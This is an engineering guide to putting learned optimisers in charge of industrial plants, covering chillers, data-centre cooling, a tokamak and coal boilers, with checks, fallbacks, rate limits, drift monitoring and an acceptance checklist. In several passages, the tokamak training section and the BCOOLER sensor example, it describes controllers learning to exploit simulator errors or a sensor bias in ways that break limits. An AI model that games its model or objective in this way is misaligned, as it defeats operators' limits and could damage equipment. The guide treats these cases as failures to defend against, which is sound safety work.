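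*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a faulty model that could have passed a replay. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, built BCOOLER, which controls the machines that chill water for a large building's air conditioning. Every five minutes it chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The existing controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use well from the other measurements alone. In early versions, the predictions did not change when some settings did.

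Luo and colleagues caught the fault by testing predicted effects. Each test changes one setting, holds everything else fixed, and compares the predicted change with the one expected from expert knowledge of cooling and the records. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needs 800 (a ton is about 3.5 kW). The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To reduce it, the researchers restricted the inputs to each prediction and trained only on data from BCOOLER's varied settings, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data. They accepted that the ordinary prediction error sometimes rose.

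Silent running adds live data. The optimiser runs in real time, but the engineer logs its recommendations without showing them to the operators, so that their choices remain an independent comparison. This can reveal mistakes in the constraints. BCOOLER had 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on measured outcomes, and facility managers had never had to write their rules down so precisely. Some combinations of constraints left no permissible setting, and some constraints forbade settings that the rule-based controller routinely chose. The team found these conflicts during live control, but silent running could have exposed many of them earlier.

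### From advice to automatic control

At first, an AI only recommended changes to the cooling in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain why Google then gave the AI direct control. Operators had learned useful practices from the advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision.

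A good safety record under human approval is not enough to justify removing the approval step. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and operators reject 19 of them. If they accept all the others, one of the 981 actions carried out is unsafe, or 0.1%. In closed loop, where every recommendation is carried out, the rate would be 2%. The engineer therefore has to examine the rejected recommendations as well as the results of the accepted ones.

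A record with no violations may still be too short to show that violations are rare. If 300 independent recommendations cause no violation, the true rate could still be 1%, since a 1% rate would produce such a run about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$). An optimiser that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 1% rate would mean about three violations a day.

When Google gave the optimiser direct control of cooling, it restricted the optimiser to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which they attribute to more data. But they measure the improvement against historical performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of it.

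Luo and colleagues made a better comparison by having BCOOLER and the rule-based controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it a strong baseline. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment has little spare capacity, and neither test covered a full year.

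*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Both systems search learned predictions for the best settings, so the label matters little to a plant engineer. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 combinations of settings with an ensemble of ten networks. It discards any combination whose predicted outcome, plus one standard deviation of the ensemble, breaks a limit. Even so, measured outcomes sometimes violated its constraints, about as often as under the rule-based controller.

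### Limits that the optimiser cannot change

The ordinary control system should enforce limits on the range and rate of change of each set point, because an error in the learned model cannot loosen them there. In Google's design, the optimiser's software checks each action against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local control system then checks it against its own constraints. The local system should reject an out-of-range recommendation rather than move it to the nearest limit, which would hide a probable fault in the model or its inputs.

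A rate limit gives people time to react. Suppose the turbine's fuel gas is at 510 °F, the optimiser recommends 530 °F, and the control system allows 2 °F every five minutes. The change then takes 50 minutes, and an operator can stop it partway if efficiency falls.

But separate rate limits can produce a combination that the optimiser never checked. Suppose it raises fuel and air by 4 units each, while the limits per step are 4 for fuel and 1 for air. After one step, the furnace receives all the extra fuel and only a quarter of the extra air. To keep the settings in proportion, the control system can shorten the whole move from the present settings $x_k$ towards the recommendation $\hat x$:

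$$x_{k+1}=x_k+t\,(\hat x-x_k),\qquad t=\min\Big(1,\;\min_i\frac{r_i}{|\hat x_i-x_{k,i}|}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the largest permitted change in setting $i$, and the inner minimum covers only the settings that change. Here $t=1/4$, so fuel and air each rise by one unit. If the validity domain is convex and contains both ends of the move, it also contains every set point on the way.

### A fallback that works from unusual conditions

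The fallback is usually the controller that ran the plant before. In the BCOOLER tests, the rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let BCOOLER act. The rule-based controller took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible settings. The developers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. Google's system also transfers control gradually, to avoid sudden changes, and keeps the optimiser and the site in constant communication. If messages stop, the plant should not hold its last set points indefinitely, because the weather and load will change. With updates every five minutes, three missed updates would be a reasonable trigger for the fallback.

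A controller that has always started from ordinary conditions may perform poorly when it takes over in the conditions an optimiser produces. BCOOLER, for instance, often made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the rule-based controller would have. Engineers should therefore force handovers at low load, at full load, at the edge of the permitted range and during a rapid change in load, and check that every measurement stays within its limit.

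### Why protection must be separate

The fallback controller reduces the number of dangerous situations, and the protection system has to deal with those that remain. If the plant reaches a dangerous state $d$ times a year and the protection system fails with probability $p$ each time, the expected number of accidents per year is $dp$. With $p=0.001$, an optimiser that raises $d$ from once in ten years to once a year raises the expected accident rate from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000, even with the same protection system. Engineers should therefore count trips and near-trips when they judge an optimiser.

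This calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same whatever caused the danger. If a learned constraint underestimates the temperature of a turbine blade at some setting, the optimiser is likely to choose that setting. A protection system that relied on the same prediction would fail there too, so $p$ would be close to 1. A trip that compares its own sensor with a fixed limit avoids this problem.

Shared sensors cause the same problem, as in a harmless case from the BCOOLER tests. The constraint limited the supply water to 45 °F, as measured by a sensor in the common pipe. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher, so BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which gave a reading of exactly 45 °F in the common pipe. If the common sensor was right, this saved energy without breaking the limit. If it was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F and the sensor error had led the optimiser to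 violate the limit. In an office, such a violation makes a room slightly warm, but a similar error in a turbine's exhaust temperature could damage the blades.

### A tokamak controller with no time for advice

Some machines are too fast for an operator to approve each action. One example is the tokamak, a ring-shaped device for fusion research that confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network sends new voltages 10,000 times a second, so careful training in a simulator had to replace an advisory stage.

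The researchers knew the simulator was unreliable in certain regions, and a controller trained in it could have learned to exploit those regions. They therefore stopped a simulated run whenever it met specified conditions and gave the controller a large negative score. They call this learned-region avoidance, and used the same method to enforce operating limits such as maximum coil currents. In each simulated run they also varied plasma properties that nobody can measure directly, such as electrical resistance, so that the controller could not depend on one assumed value.

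The trained network ran on the real machine without further adjustment. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after 0.087 seconds. In the main test, which lasted about a second, the aim was to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the plasma's shape within 2 cm. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. For four more difficult shapes, they were at most 3.5 kA and 1.6 cm.

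Learned-region avoidance also helped with a hardware fault. The power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. After the researchers marked currents near zero as undesirable, the controller learned to request higher voltages as the current crossed zero.

The method has two limitations for plant engineers. First, it works only for regions already known to be unreliable, but a model fitted to plant data can also be wrong in places nobody suspects. Second, the stopping conditions exist only in training. The network that runs the machine has learned to avoid the known unreliable regions, but nothing in the network forces it to, so the plant still needs limits enforced outside the network.

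### Combustion optimisers on coal-fired boilers

Power stations have used neural networks in closed loop since at least the 1990s. A 1998 conference paper, *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*, reports that nitrogen oxides (NOx) fell by up to 60% and heat rate improved by up to 2% at several commercial coal-fired boilers. These are best-case figures, so an engineer can't count on matching them.

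*Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (James, McDermott and colleagues, 2008) describes a $19 million project at a three-unit power station in Illinois. The ordinary control system still set the total fuel and air needed for the required power. The optimiser adjusted how the boiler distributed them, typically through 25 to 50 small corrections that it changed every few minutes. Operators could switch off the optimiser or exclude individual corrections.

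Average NOx fell by 12–14%, against a target of 5%. Heat rate improved by 0.67–0.7%, less than half the target of 1.5%. James and colleagues explain that the optimiser prioritised NOx and stable combustion, and that different priorities could have met the heat-rate target. This is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. The energy content of the coal also fell during the project, which could have hidden some of the improvement. NeuCo, which sells the software, wrote the report and paid 55% of the project's cost.

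*Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping* describes how a team from Taber International and the University of Utah took an optimiser from prototype to deployment on a coal-fired boiler between 2019 and 2023. The team also installed new sensors to measure the flue gas above the superheater, which suggests that a plant's existing instruments may not be enough.

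Developers or suppliers wrote most of these accounts, and they have little reason to publicise a system that a plant later switched off. The published cases therefore cannot show how often such projects fail.

### What security agencies recommend

Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The document is non-binding guidance on machine learning in general, and the right-hand column below applies it to a learned optimiser.

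| Recommendation | For a learned optimiser |
|---|---|
| Check whether an established technology would meet the need | Tune the existing controller first, and measure the gain against that |
| Test on dedicated equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in production | Use replay and a simulator connected to real control hardware before any live trial |
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | Stay at the advisory stage until there are points where operators can intervene |
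| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Write down the violations and prediction errors that trigger the fallback |
| Log inputs and outputs under a separate identity for the AI system | Record each recommendation, the model version and the set points that the plant actually applied |
| Keep operators' manual skills | Schedule regular periods without the optimiser |

CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. An advisory optimiser fits this easily, because a person can enter the settings. A closed-loop optimiser in the cloud needs a path back into the plant, so running it on site is a simpler way to meet this preference.

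The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety requirements for critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. They also advise against using large language models for safety decisions. Plant owners therefore have another reason to keep learned components out of the protection system. They can then show that the protection system meets its existing safety standard without certifying a neural network.

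### When the validity domain goes out of date

A validity domain describes the plant as it was when the records were made. Suppose the turbine's gas supply changes and each pound contains 5% less energy. To produce 390 MW, the turbine would need 49.9 lb/s of gas instead of 47.4. The old box bounds would reject this flow, because it is just above the highest on record (49.83 lb/s), and would accept 47.4 lb/s, which no longer supplies enough energy. The distance from the data would not reveal the change, because the energy content of the gas is not one of the model's inputs.

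Equipment and sensors change too. Luo and colleagues note that dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and that cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensor readings drift slowly, then jump when somebody recalibrates the sensors. In the Illinois project, James and colleagues found that a model could become obsolete within weeks. They trained two NOx models to the same accuracy and retuned only one every night. The retuned model later made clearly better predictions.

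However, frequent retraining can hide a fault. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.05 °F a day. A model that retrains every night is never more than about 0.05 °F out, so its errors look normal. A frozen copy of the original model would be 3 °F out after 60 days. Engineers should therefore keep a frozen copy for monitoring, even if the optimiser uses a newer model.

A cumulative sum detects slow changes well. If $e_k$ is the frozen model's average error on day $k$ and $\sigma$ is the normal standard deviation of that daily average, the engineer calculates

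$$S_k=\max\!\big(0,\;S_{k-1}+e_k/\sigma-0.5\big)$$

and investigates when $S_k$ exceeds 5. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average, so it triggers the alarm after about ten days. A second sum, with the sign of $e_k$ reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model's error grows slowly | Ageing equipment or sensor drift | Check the instruments, then retrain |
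| Frozen model's error jumps | New fuel, cleaning, recalibration or changed control logic | Return to advice and collect new records |
| Two sensors that should agree move apart | Sensor fault | Use the fallback until somebody repairs the sensor |
| Ordinary operation often falls outside the validity domain | The plant has changed, or the domain is too tight | Recalculate the domain from recent records |
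| Measured gains fall well below predicted gains | Model exploitation or an outdated model | Tighten the domain and repeat the tests of predicted effects |
| Operators switch off more of the settings | Poor advice, or a problem that the data do not show | Ask them why |

The right retraining interval depends on how quickly the plant changes. BCOOLER retrained its model every day, while DeepThermal's developers planned to retrain theirs every few months. Each new model replaces part of a tested system, so it should meet fixed conditions before the optimiser uses it. It should predict the most recent weeks at least as well as the current model, using records that neither has trained on, and pass the same tests of predicted effects. The engineer should recalculate the validity domain and the margins at the same time, and keep the old model ready in case the new one performs badly. With daily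 retraining, software has to run these tests automatically and keep the old model if the new one fails any of them.

New records can also become less informative once the optimiser controls the plant, because it may keep choosing similar settings. To vary the records, BCOOLER deliberately made an exploratory choice 5% of the time, among settings that met its constraints. The Illinois optimiser could also experiment, by changing one rarely used correction at a time and keeping the change only if the result improved. These experiments need the same external limits as any other recommendation.

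### Acceptance checklist

Before closing the loop, the engineer should have written evidence for each of these points:

1. Someone has tuned the existing controller, and the expected gain is measured against it.
2. The model predicts the right direction and approximate size of the effect of every setting the optimiser may change.
3. Recommendations satisfy the known balances and stay inside a validity domain whose threshold comes from separate periods of operation.
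4. Silent running has covered the usual range of load and weather, including periods with missing or faulty data.
5. Measured gains in the advisory stage agree with predicted gains within the measurement error, and someone has reviewed every recommendation that operators refused.
6. The ordinary control system enforces range and rate limits that the optimiser cannot change.
7. The fallback has taken over successfully at low load, at full load, at the edge of the permitted range and after a loss of communication.
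8. The protection system has its own sensors and fixed limits, and takes no input from the optimiser or its model.
9. Operators can switch the optimiser off at any time, and only a person can switch it back on after an automatic handover.
10. The logs contain every recommendation, the set points actually applied, the model version and the reason for each handover.
11. A named person receives the monitoring alarms and has the authority to return the plant to advice or ordinary control.
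12. Written rules specify when to retrain, which tests a new model must pass, and which changes to fuel or equipment send the optimiser back to an earlier stage.
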